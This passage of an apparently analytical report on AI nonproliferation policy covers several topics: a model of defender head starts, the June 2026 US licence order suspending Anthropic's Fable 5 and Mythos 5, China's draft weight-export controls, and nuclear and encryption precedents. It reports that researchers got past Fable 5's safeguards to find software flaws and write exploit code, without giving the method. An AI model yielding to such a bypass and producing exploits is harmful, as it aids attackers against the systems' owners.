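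The opportunists, whom premises 2 and 3 of the nonproliferation argument are about, gain the most. Someone who worries mainly about Chinese intelligence can read the table as a case for release, and someone who worries about a lone extremist can read it as a case for restriction. How much the extremist's gain matters depends on what he can do with the model, and so far he seems able to do less with it in biology than in hacking.

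A rate of zero for opportunists is realistic only if nobody else releases a comparable model. If another developer released one after six months on average, the opportunists' rate would be 2, and an earlier release would add only 0.14 of the capability's value after a year. A single developer that holds back therefore achieves much less than an agreement among all the developers who could release a similar model. Moonshot could fairly say in July that another open model would soon have matched K3, but every other developer can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, opportunists get the capability without any delay.

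### A head start for defenders

A developer could also give the model to selected defenders first and publish it later. This helps only if the defenders install their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Commey gives the probability as:

P = *μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

Here *μ* is the rate at which defenders turn access into working protection, *λ* is the sophisticated adversaries' rate and *τ* is the length of the head start in years. Commey assumes a *μ* of 2.5, which means defenders take about five months on average to put protection in place. The first part of the formula is then 2.5 ÷ 3.45, or 0.72. With a head start of six months, the second part is 1 − e^(−1.725), or 0.82. Multiplying the two gives a typical defender about a 60% chance of being ready in time.

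Doubling the head start to a year raises the chance only to 70%, and no head start could raise it above 72%, because some adversaries would find a substitute before defenders were protected. If protection takes two years on average, as it might for a power company with old control systems, a one-year head start gives only a 26% chance. Speeding up defenders therefore helps more than lengthening the head start. In July 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house to pass flaws found with AI to the people who can fix them. It might speed up defenders, but it has not yet reported how quickly anyone fixes the flaws.

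Moonshot opened hosted access to K3 to everyone at once, so the eleven days between its announcement and publication did not give defenders this kind of head start. If only defenders had received access during that time, the same assumptions would give them about a 7% chance of being ready.

Commey assumed all these rates rather than estimating them from data, and says they can't be inferred from the evidence on model lags and hacking costs. To see how much the results depend on such choices, Commey ran the full model with 2,048 combinations of inputs. The full model also counts the wider benefits of release and the disadvantage of never being able to recall the weights. Immediate release with safeguards came out best in 44% of the combinations, a head start followed by release in 31%, permanent restriction in 18% and release with minimal safeguards in 7%. These percentages are not probabilities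 that a policy is right. When Commey allowed the inputs to vary more widely, permanent restriction came out best in 32% of combinations, almost as often as immediate release with safeguards.

The results depended especially on the amount of misuse by opportunists. Permanent restriction was best in 2.5% of cases when misuse was in the lowest quarter of its assumed range, and in 38% when it was in the highest quarter. Nobody has measured this misuse for K3 or any other open model. Developers and governments could more easily record how long defenders take to install a fix after receiving a model, and how often hosted models refuse legitimate security work. Without such records, a company that limits its best model to selected partners cannot show that the partners used the time to protect anyone.

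## The US licence order on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5

A government can order a developer under its authority to withdraw a hosted model. In June 2026, the United States required a licence before any foreign person could use Anthropic's two newest models. The order restricted who could use the finished models but did not restrict training, so it is a more direct test of nonproliferation than the chip controls are.

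### From voluntary review to a licence requirement

At the start of June, government policy relied on voluntary cooperation from AI developers. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), required agencies to set up classified tests of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing such a model to other trusted partners, and could select those partners together with officials. This part of the order did not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing a model. The agencies had 60 days to design the framework, so it did not yet exist when Anthropic released its new models a week later.

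On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, the company's defensive cybersecurity programme. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

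On Friday 12 June at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a Bloomberg account, reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company gave foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

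Two weeks later, Lutnick eased the restrictions. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that his letter of 26 June let more than 100 American institutions, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. The letter did not mention Fable 5. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that he withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June.

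| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | General public | About 50 partner organisations |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | More than 100 US institutions |
| From 1 July | General public | Approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

Around the time of the withdrawal, Anthropic promised government testers early access to its strongest models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious misuse, and computing power for research (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The company describes these commitments as an extension of earlier cooperation, not as the terms of a licence. It also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique that had alarmed officials. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it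 also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

The government kept some control. In his 26 June letter, Lutnick reserved the right to revise the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. The Commerce Department could still withdraw access after 30 June, according to *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), Ya Libnan's repost of an Axios article. Anthropic also continued to consult the government about which additional US and foreign partners should get Mythos 5.

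### Competing accounts of the trigger

Lutnick wrote on 12 June that there was an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. The regulation he relied on requires such a finding. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details to support the finding, so explanations of what prompted the order come from companies, officials and unnamed sources.

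The best-documented explanation for the order is a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the exploit demonstration. This is good evidence that the reported results added little to what attackers already had. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the comparison does not show what else the technique might have got Fable 5 to do.

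US officials may also have been worried about China. Semafor reports that they thought Mythos had gone to partners with close Chinese links, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a separate, single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to the model and might distill it. Anthropic says officials never raised the issue. A suspect partner would not by itself explain the order, because the government could have asked Anthropic to remove that partner without cutting off the public.

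Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Trump administration had put the company on a national security blacklist. That dispute gives outsiders a reason to want more than the government's word about the danger, though it does not show that the June order was retaliation.

### The government's case

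Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. A member asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had complained to the White House. Kessler would not confirm it, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He said the order rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that such assessments were the job of CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong, but even strong safeguards can have a serious gap.

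The export lawyer Loveless gives a more general defence in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Export controls have long covered software and other intangible technology. If officials think foreigners could unlock dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical dispute afterwards. This is reasonable for a hosted model, because the developer can restore access if the fear proves unfounded.

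How often a government would use such a power depends on its test for danger. Hoefer distinguishes an incremental-risk test, under which a model is dangerous only if it gives an adversary something unavailable elsewhere, from a capability-based test, under which having a dangerous ability is enough. Anthropic's defence relies on the incremental-risk test. A capability-based test is easier to apply, since officials don't have to keep track of every other model, but it covers far more models. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, nearly all new releases would stop. In that case, nonproliferation would become a pause on releases, though not on training.

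Anthropic has since proposed a scale for rating bypasses, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could find the technique. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on at least the first measure. Officials could use a published scale to explain why they suspended one model and not another, but companies should not be the only ones to set the scores.

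The order also put pressure on other developers, and probably made it harder for them to decline government requests to limit a release. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. On the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and described this as a short-term step.

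### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which BIS sends to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. In an analysis on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that allows BIS to require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries.

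Both grounds raise problems. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), four House members from both parties asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act sets out for emerging technologies. Kessler later said there had been no interagency review and that the type of letter used for the order did not require one. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the military-intelligence finding some factual basis. But the regulation concerns specific countries, and the firm knows of no precedent for applying it to every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

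The order also depended on a new idea of what an export is. Export rules cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use something. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export", which is how the order could apply to Anthropic's foreign staff in California. Sending a model's weights to London would fit these categories fairly well, and the Diffusion Rule had briefly treated weights this way. But when a customer in London uses a hosted model, they send a question and get an answer, and the weights stay on the provider's server. As Reddie (2026) puts it in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, the customer gains access to a capability without possessing the technology.

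BIS had previously said, in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software was not an export if the customer received no technology or source code. Mayer Brown reads the unpassed Remote Access Security Act as further evidence that BIS lacked the power to control remote access.

The government could have argued that each answer is an export because the user receives it, but an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog explains why that argument fits the letter badly. Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not say what controlled information their answers might contain. The answers also did not exist yet, and BIS has said that potential access alone does not count as releasing information.

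Mayer Brown suggests a better method, in which BIS would publish the technical features that make a model dangerous and put such models in a holding category for newly controlled items. Every developer would then know in advance whether its model was covered. Companies could plan, and critics could challenge the standard before a shutdown. This would not settle whether hosted access is an export.

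### Who lost access

The order showed how quickly a state can stop the use of a hosted model. Anthropic shut down a service used by hundreds of millions of people the same day it received the letter. By contrast, the Commerce Department's investigation of the chip buyer Megaspeed has lasted more than two years.

The suspension may also have slowed imitation. American agencies allege that Moonshot used Fable 5's output to train Kimi K3. If so, the order roughly halved the time Moonshot had to collect that output, because Fable 5 was offline for about 19 of the 37 days between its release and Moonshot's announcement of K3.

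Nationality is a poor guide to who is dangerous. The government's letter allowed an American criminal to use Fable 5 but not a Canadian hospital or a French engineer at an American power company, though in practice all of them lost access. Two days later, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the models weakened allies' cyber capabilities. Network defenders lost a tool, while attackers could still use other models.

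The 26 June exemption was easier to follow because it named organisations. A developer can check whether a customer is on a list, and an approved company does not have to separate its foreign employees from the rest. A list works for a specialised tool like Mythos 5, but not for a public service like Fable 5. For Fable 5, the government could have restricted access by location, as Anthropic already did for unsupported countries. This would have spared most American and allied users, but it would have been easier to evade, as the reseller who returned within days of Anthropic's ban in May showed.

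### How allies and customers reacted

The European Commission said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners. Shortly before the order, it had published plans to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology. Peers in the House of Lords questioned the British government about dependence on American companies. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reports that the minister, Baroness Lloyd, avoided the point about national security but stressed the need for British AI capabilities. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted trusted partners to help set common standards instead of having controls imposed on them.

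The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that European researchers disagreed about how to respond. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for joint investment on the model of Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not build competitors to Fable 5 and should secure access through contracts backed by trade threats. The economics support Röttger's view, at least for the next few years. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of building a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI. But a contract with Anthropic would not have helped in June, because the company had to obey the US government.

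This weakness also underlies the argument that the order pushes users towards Chinese open models, which Washington cannot switch off. If many customers moved, the order would give Chinese developers more users and influence, even though it was meant to keep dangerous capabilities from China.

Public reactions show little sign of a rush to China, although the incentive is real. European officials mostly talked about building their own models or securing access to American ones. In late June, while the restrictions were still in force, the European Union and several of its members joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains. By July, the Commission was negotiating with Anthropic for access to Mythos. A.J. Bhadelia of the AI company Cohere expected governments to work with American suppliers where they could and "build around what we can't". Matthias Hein of the University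 of Tübingen warned against relying on commercial companies to keep releasing their weights. Businesses may behave differently from governments, since they can adopt an open model without announcing it. A second shutdown would probably have a larger effect than the first, because customers could no longer treat it as an accident.

### What has followed

No court has decided whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June because it had built its platform around Fable 5. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company claimed the government had exceeded its powers under the export control act. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. A suspension of a few weeks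 can easily end before a judge rules on it, so the next company to receive such a letter may know no more about its rights.

The government has not turned the June order into a standing rule for hosted models. Kessler told Congress that he expected more rules on frontier releases, but that more regulation did not necessarily mean more security. The remote-access rule of November 2026 concerns chips and servers, though it can affect hosted models indirectly. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule's licence requirement also applies when computing power above the threshold is used to supply models to companies from the listed countries. But the rule does not classify a customer's use of a model on an American server as an export.

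BIS does not appear to have issued a second order of this kind, although it sends these letters privately and a company might not disclose one. The House members asked in June whether other developers had received similar letters. WilmerHale notes that the November rule gives BIS another power to impose licence requirements through individual letters, for advanced chips and related items.

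## China's draft controls on exporting model weights

China, unlike the United States, can decide whether Moonshot or DeepSeek may publish a model. On 16 October 2026, its Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed in Announcement No. 48 to add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of export bans and restrictions. Of these, 23 concern AI, including the weights of very large models, and the rest concern solar power and biomedicine.

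China has kept this catalogue since 2001. A company may not export a prohibited technology and needs a licence to export a restricted one. For everything else, it only has to register its export contracts. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Beijing law firm's guide to the announcement, counts 6 of the AI entries as prohibited and 17 as restricted.

### The draft and the duty already in force

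The additions to the catalogue are a draft, and the public could comment on them until 15 November. The ministries do not appear to have published a final version by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still calls the announcement a consultation draft, though the law firm may have written the piece before comments closed.

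A separate requirement to register exports took effect on 16 October and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. A company must register before it sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. The requirement also covers exports already under way, and the commerce ministry can add other cases. Registration is mainly meant to show the ministry what companies are exporting, and it is not a licence. ChinaTalk (2026) found no earlier revision of the catalogue that made companies register exports while the additions were still a draft. It infers that Beijing wants better data before deciding what to license.

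### Which models the draft would cover

The most important entry for nonproliferation restricts the "core technology" of large models. That means the weights and important checkpoints, as well as source code, architecture and methods for training and running the model efficiently. A model is covered if it meets any one of three tests:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train it, the same figure as in the abandoned American Diffusion Rule.
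- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten at the time of export, on measures that include overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide use, safety and training efficiency.

Epoch AI, cited by ChinaTalk, estimates that the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the first threshold. No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached that threshold, but four had exceeded the second: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B.

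The two tests give such different results because many Chinese developers use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model works on each token. As a rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per active parameter per token. The name of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active for each token. Alibaba would have to train such a model on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. If all 2.4 trillion parameters were active, about 7 trillion tokens would be enough.

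The parameter test therefore covers models that the computation test misses. It is easier to avoid, since a company could stop at 1.9 trillion parameters, but companies may not want to keep their models that small. Alibaba announced in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models are still below 2 trillion, but ChinaTalk expects their next ones to exceed that.

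The top-ten test is the least predictable. The draft names no ranking body, and published rankings often disagree. A fairly weak model could qualify because many people use it or because it is unusually safe.

Under this test, a model can also drop out of the top ten as better ones appear, and a company might then be free to export it. The commerce ministry also plans to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue. Easing controls on older models makes sense if the aim is to protect a commercial lead, but it does little to keep terrorists from getting an ability that is still dangerous after better models appear.

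Other entries deal with dangerous abilities more directly. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malicious code and changes it to escape detection, if the technology meets set thresholds and could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI that helps find software flaws would need a licence if it exceeds certain benchmarks. The biomedical entries would ban the export of gain-of-function methods, which give a pathogen new or stronger abilities. The National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) adds that the exemptions for other biomedical technology do not apply to this ban.

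The draft also restricts models based on their training data. It would ban the export of models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive official category, and require a licence for models trained on "important data". A model would be exempt from the licence requirement if important data made up no more than 0.1% of its training data and it met several other conditions. According to The Straits Times, models that meet the size and ranking tests are covered only if they were also trained on important data. The law firms Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal instead treat important data as a separate criterion, so on their reading a model like Kimi K3 would be covered whatever its training data.

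### How the route abroad changes the rule

A model that meets one of the tests would not always need a licence. According to *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the Chinese news site IT之家's copy of the commerce ministry's answers about the draft, the controls depend on whether a restricted technology moves from China to another country.

| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Proposed treatment |
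|---|---|
| Hosted access through an API, app or website | No licence |
| A lightweight version on the user's own device | No licence |
| Servers abroad that the Chinese developer owns | Automatic licence possible |
| Weights delivered to a foreign customer | Ordinary licence |
| Weights published for everyone | Automatic licence planned |
| Weights already public | No licence |

The American order of June 2026 took the opposite approach to hosted access. China's approach avoids the legal doubts about that order and is a reasonable way to limit misuse, as long as the developer monitors its service.

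The exemption for devices is harder to defend on those grounds, since nobody can monitor a model on someone else's laptop. The exemption's scope largely depends on how small a "lightweight" model must be, which the ministry has not said. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns companies not to assume that labeling a model "on-device" will exempt it.

The draft excludes public technology, so Kimi K3 would remain free to circulate because Moonshot published its weights in July. ChinaTalk points out that this exclusion gives other companies a reason to release their largest models before the final rules arrive. The draft could therefore speed up the spread of powerful models for a few months, even though it is meant to slow it.

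### Whether open-weight releases would slow down

So far, the government has let open releases continue. On 22 October, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The report was probably meant to reassure the industry. It also suggests that officials expect companies to register before they publish weights, although the announcement does not list publication among the cases that require registration. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases, according to ChinaTalk.

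The ministry intends the final rules to let companies publish almost as soon as they file the paperwork. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute doubts this is clear enough to rely on. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Colville thinks the new requirements could delay or prevent Chinese developers' work with foreign cloud providers to offer their best open models.

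An ordinary licence would be much slower. In the two-step procedure that Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes, the exporter first asks the local authorities for permission to negotiate, which they have 30 working days to decide. After signing a contract, it applies for the licence, which can take another 15 working days. The two steps could take nine weeks in total, whereas Moonshot published K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model. The procedure is also designed for exports under a contract with a foreign customer, and a public release involves neither.

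The ministries would therefore need a separate procedure for publication, and how much power they gained would depend on its details. A licence granted automatically for a completed form would do nothing to prevent misuse, but if officials could withhold it from a model that failed a safety test, China would have a checkpoint before publication. For now, the columnist Thorbecke seems right to conclude, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, that Beijing is making clear it can stop the outflow of models but is not doing so.

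The power could affect developers even if officials never use it. A company that plans a 5-trillion-parameter model has a reason to avoid a release that would embarrass the government. Moonshot removed hacking data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced less than three weeks after the draft appeared. The ministry says it consulted major companies beforehand, so Moonshot may have known about the draft early, but there is no public evidence that it influenced the decision to remove the data.

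### Security, intellectual property and leverage

The commerce ministry's stated reason for the controls is close to the argument for nonproliferation. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that the ministry warned that non-state actors or malicious entities could acquire these technologies and threaten "the shared security of humanity". The ministry also wants countries to jointly address the risks of AI technology spreading and escaping control. Its word for this spread, *kuosan*, is also the Chinese word for nuclear proliferation.

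According to ChinaTalk, the entries on frontier models, chip design and computing clusters mainly protect intellectual property, while those on hacking and training data mainly concern state security. Chinese officials may see no conflict between the two aims, since Xi Jinping tied intellectual property to national security in a 2020 speech that ChinaTalk quotes.

The catalogue's history suggests a third aim, bargaining power. In recent years, China has mostly added technologies in which it dominates world production, such as those for processing rare earths, magnets and battery materials. It added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business. The registration duty also covers deals like Meta's attempt to buy Manus, a Chinese AI company that had moved to Singapore. Meta signed that deal in December 2025, and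 Chinese reviews later led to its reversal. Under the new system, officials could block a similar deal through export controls, even if the company had left China.

Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that the draft could be a response to Western "sovereignty requirements" on AI and other technologies, according to Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*.

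Under the draft, selling a large model's weights to a foreign bank would require an ordinary licence, while publishing them would require only an automatic one. This is a good reason to doubt that misuse is the main concern behind the entry on large models. A government worried about terrorists would be strictest about publication, which gives everyone the weights, and could be more relaxed about the sale.

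Protecting intellectual property does not fully explain this either, because publication gives the weights away. But developers can publish weights and still keep their training data and code secret, and openness has won Chinese companies users and trust abroad. The draft would preserve that advantage while giving officials a say when a foreign company tries to acquire something unpublished. The ministry's security argument is much more convincing for the ban on exporting gain-of-function methods, because it is hard to see what commercial advantage that ban protects.

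### The prospect of agreement with the United States

American and Chinese controls do not yet form a shared nonproliferation regime. The United States mainly restricts chips and has abolished its control on weights, while China proposes to restrict weights and methods. Each country's rules target foreign countries and companies, including the other's. To share a regime, the two governments would at least have to agree on which capabilities are too dangerous to spread and who should not get them, and have some way to detect violations.

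China and the United States are also favouring different partners. China's commerce ministry promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed, while the United States has gathered its own partners in Pax Silica.

Separate national rules could still achieve part of the same result without a treaty. If American companies kept their most dangerous models on their own servers, and China refused to let its companies publish equivalent weights, a criminal would have far fewer places to find such a model. China would have to judge open releases by what they could help an attacker do, which the draft's main entry on large models does not do. Developers in other countries would eventually become a problem too, as the cost of matching today's models fell.

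The AI dialogue between the US and China has produced little on nonproliferation in public. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) compares the two governments' accounts of the September summit between Trump and Xi. The US announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. China added that the countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", which was the closest either account came to mentioning nonproliferation. The arrangements include no verification or enforcement.

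In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that he expected the two sides to warn each other of serious incidents and to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. His reported remarks do not mention weights or open models. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this agreement, and that Trump spoke against any global regulation of the technology.

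The exchange on testing may be the most useful part for nonproliferation, because the two governments could more easily agree on which models to withhold if they measured hacking or biological skill in the same way. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, describe unofficial groundwork, including talks between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University since 2019 and a Brookings report this year on a common understanding of AI risks from non-state actors. They want the governments to seek common ground on keeping AI from helping anyone acquire biological or chemical weapons. Both governments could agree on that aim without giving up much, but China would have to accept limits on open releases to pursue it. Chip controls could also be an obstacle. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*,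 in The Straits Times, reports that they were still in dispute after the Shenzhen meeting. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in December.

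## Nuclear power, encryption and satellite navigation as precedents

If the United States and China agreed on which AI capabilities should not spread, most other countries would have had no say in the decision. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, is the main case in which a few powerful states persuaded almost every other country to give up a dangerous technology, partly by offering something in return. The United States also tried to control encryption and satellite navigation, but it offered other countries much less, and they found or built alternatives.

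### The nuclear bargain

The treaty's text, in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, from the UN's disarmament office, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China meet this definition, and any other country can join only as a state without nuclear weapons. The main terms are:

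- Under Articles I and II, the five may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states to make them. The remaining members may not make or acquire them.
- Under Article III, members without weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all their nuclear material. Any member that sells nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without weapons must make sure that inspections cover it.
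- Article IV confirms every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and promises the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge.
- Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires more of states without nuclear weapons than of the five recognised nuclear powers. States without weapons renounce them on joining, while the five promise only to negotiate disarmament, with no fixed deadline. The five do not have to accept inspections, and each can block an amendment. Article IV does not say how much nuclear technology anyone must supply. But members also become safer when their neighbours renounce nuclear weapons, and for many this was probably worth more than help with reactors.

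### The treaty's record

The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 with 43 members and now has 191, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). Some counts give 190 because members dispute whether the withdrawal North Korea announced in 2003 was valid. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined.

Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the original five, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) cites an estimate of 12,241 warheads in January 2025, 90% of them American or Russian. Of the four newer nuclear powers, only North Korea had joined the treaty before it got the bomb. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. The treaty has a good record on proliferation,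 but it is not the only reason that fewer countries have the bomb than Kennedy feared, since many had American protection or never wanted a weapon.

Violations are harder to count because governments dispute many of the accusations. The IAEA's board has formally found six countries in breach of their inspection agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Syria and Iran. During the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites while the country ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. Iraq's case led to wider powers for the IAEA in countries that agree to them, including the right to take environmental samples, which can reveal undeclared work.

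Iran could become the second member to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In September 2026, the IAEA voted to take Iran's alleged non-compliance to the UN Security Council, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reports. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* describes a confidential IAEA report from November. Iran has about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. Inspectors have not seen the sites that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025, and the agency does not know the exact location of another enrichment plant, at Isfahan.

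On 12 November, the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, asked the authorities to study withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026). Iran remains a member and officially denies seeking a weapon. Article X of the treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A country can therefore build up nuclear technology with the treaty's help and then withdraw. Iran complains that membership did not protect it from attack, and other governments will notice this too.

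### India's test and the risk in sharing

India showed in 1974 that civilian nuclear help can contribute to a weapons programme. Canada had supplied it with a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States had supplied heavy water to run it. India promised to use the reactor peacefully, but the reactor was not subject to international inspections. India separated plutonium from the spent fuel and in May 1974 exploded a device, which it called a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The NPT bans members without nuclear weapons from having any nuclear explosive device, whatever its stated purpose, but India did not violate the treaty because it had never joined.

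Supplier countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which set common conditions for exports. In 2008, the group exempted India from its main condition, although India still had nuclear weapons and had not joined the treaty. Countries that had given up weapons to get civilian technology could see that India had obtained both.

The treaty also provides for sharing the benefits of a technology without sharing the technology itself. In the 1960s, engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours. Article V promised countries without nuclear weapons the benefits of such explosions at a low price that excluded research costs, but did not give them the devices. Interest in the idea faded and no country received the service, so Article V is a precedent for the principle but not evidence of how well it works.

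Diverting civilian technology, as India did, is in one respect easier with AI chips. India needed a separate plant to extract plutonium, but a hospital or university can switch a computing cluster from medical research to training a hacking model by loading different software. An inspector who only counted the chips would not detect the change.

### Encryption and the limits of controlling software

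Woodward and Rogoyski recount that American export law in the 1990s treated strong encryption as a weapon, because officials did not want hostile states to be able to communicate in secret. Companies could generally export only products with short keys, often 40 bits long. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion. A computer testing a million keys per second could try them all in about 13 days. The same computer would take about 10²⁵ years to try all the values of the 128-bit keys available to American customers.

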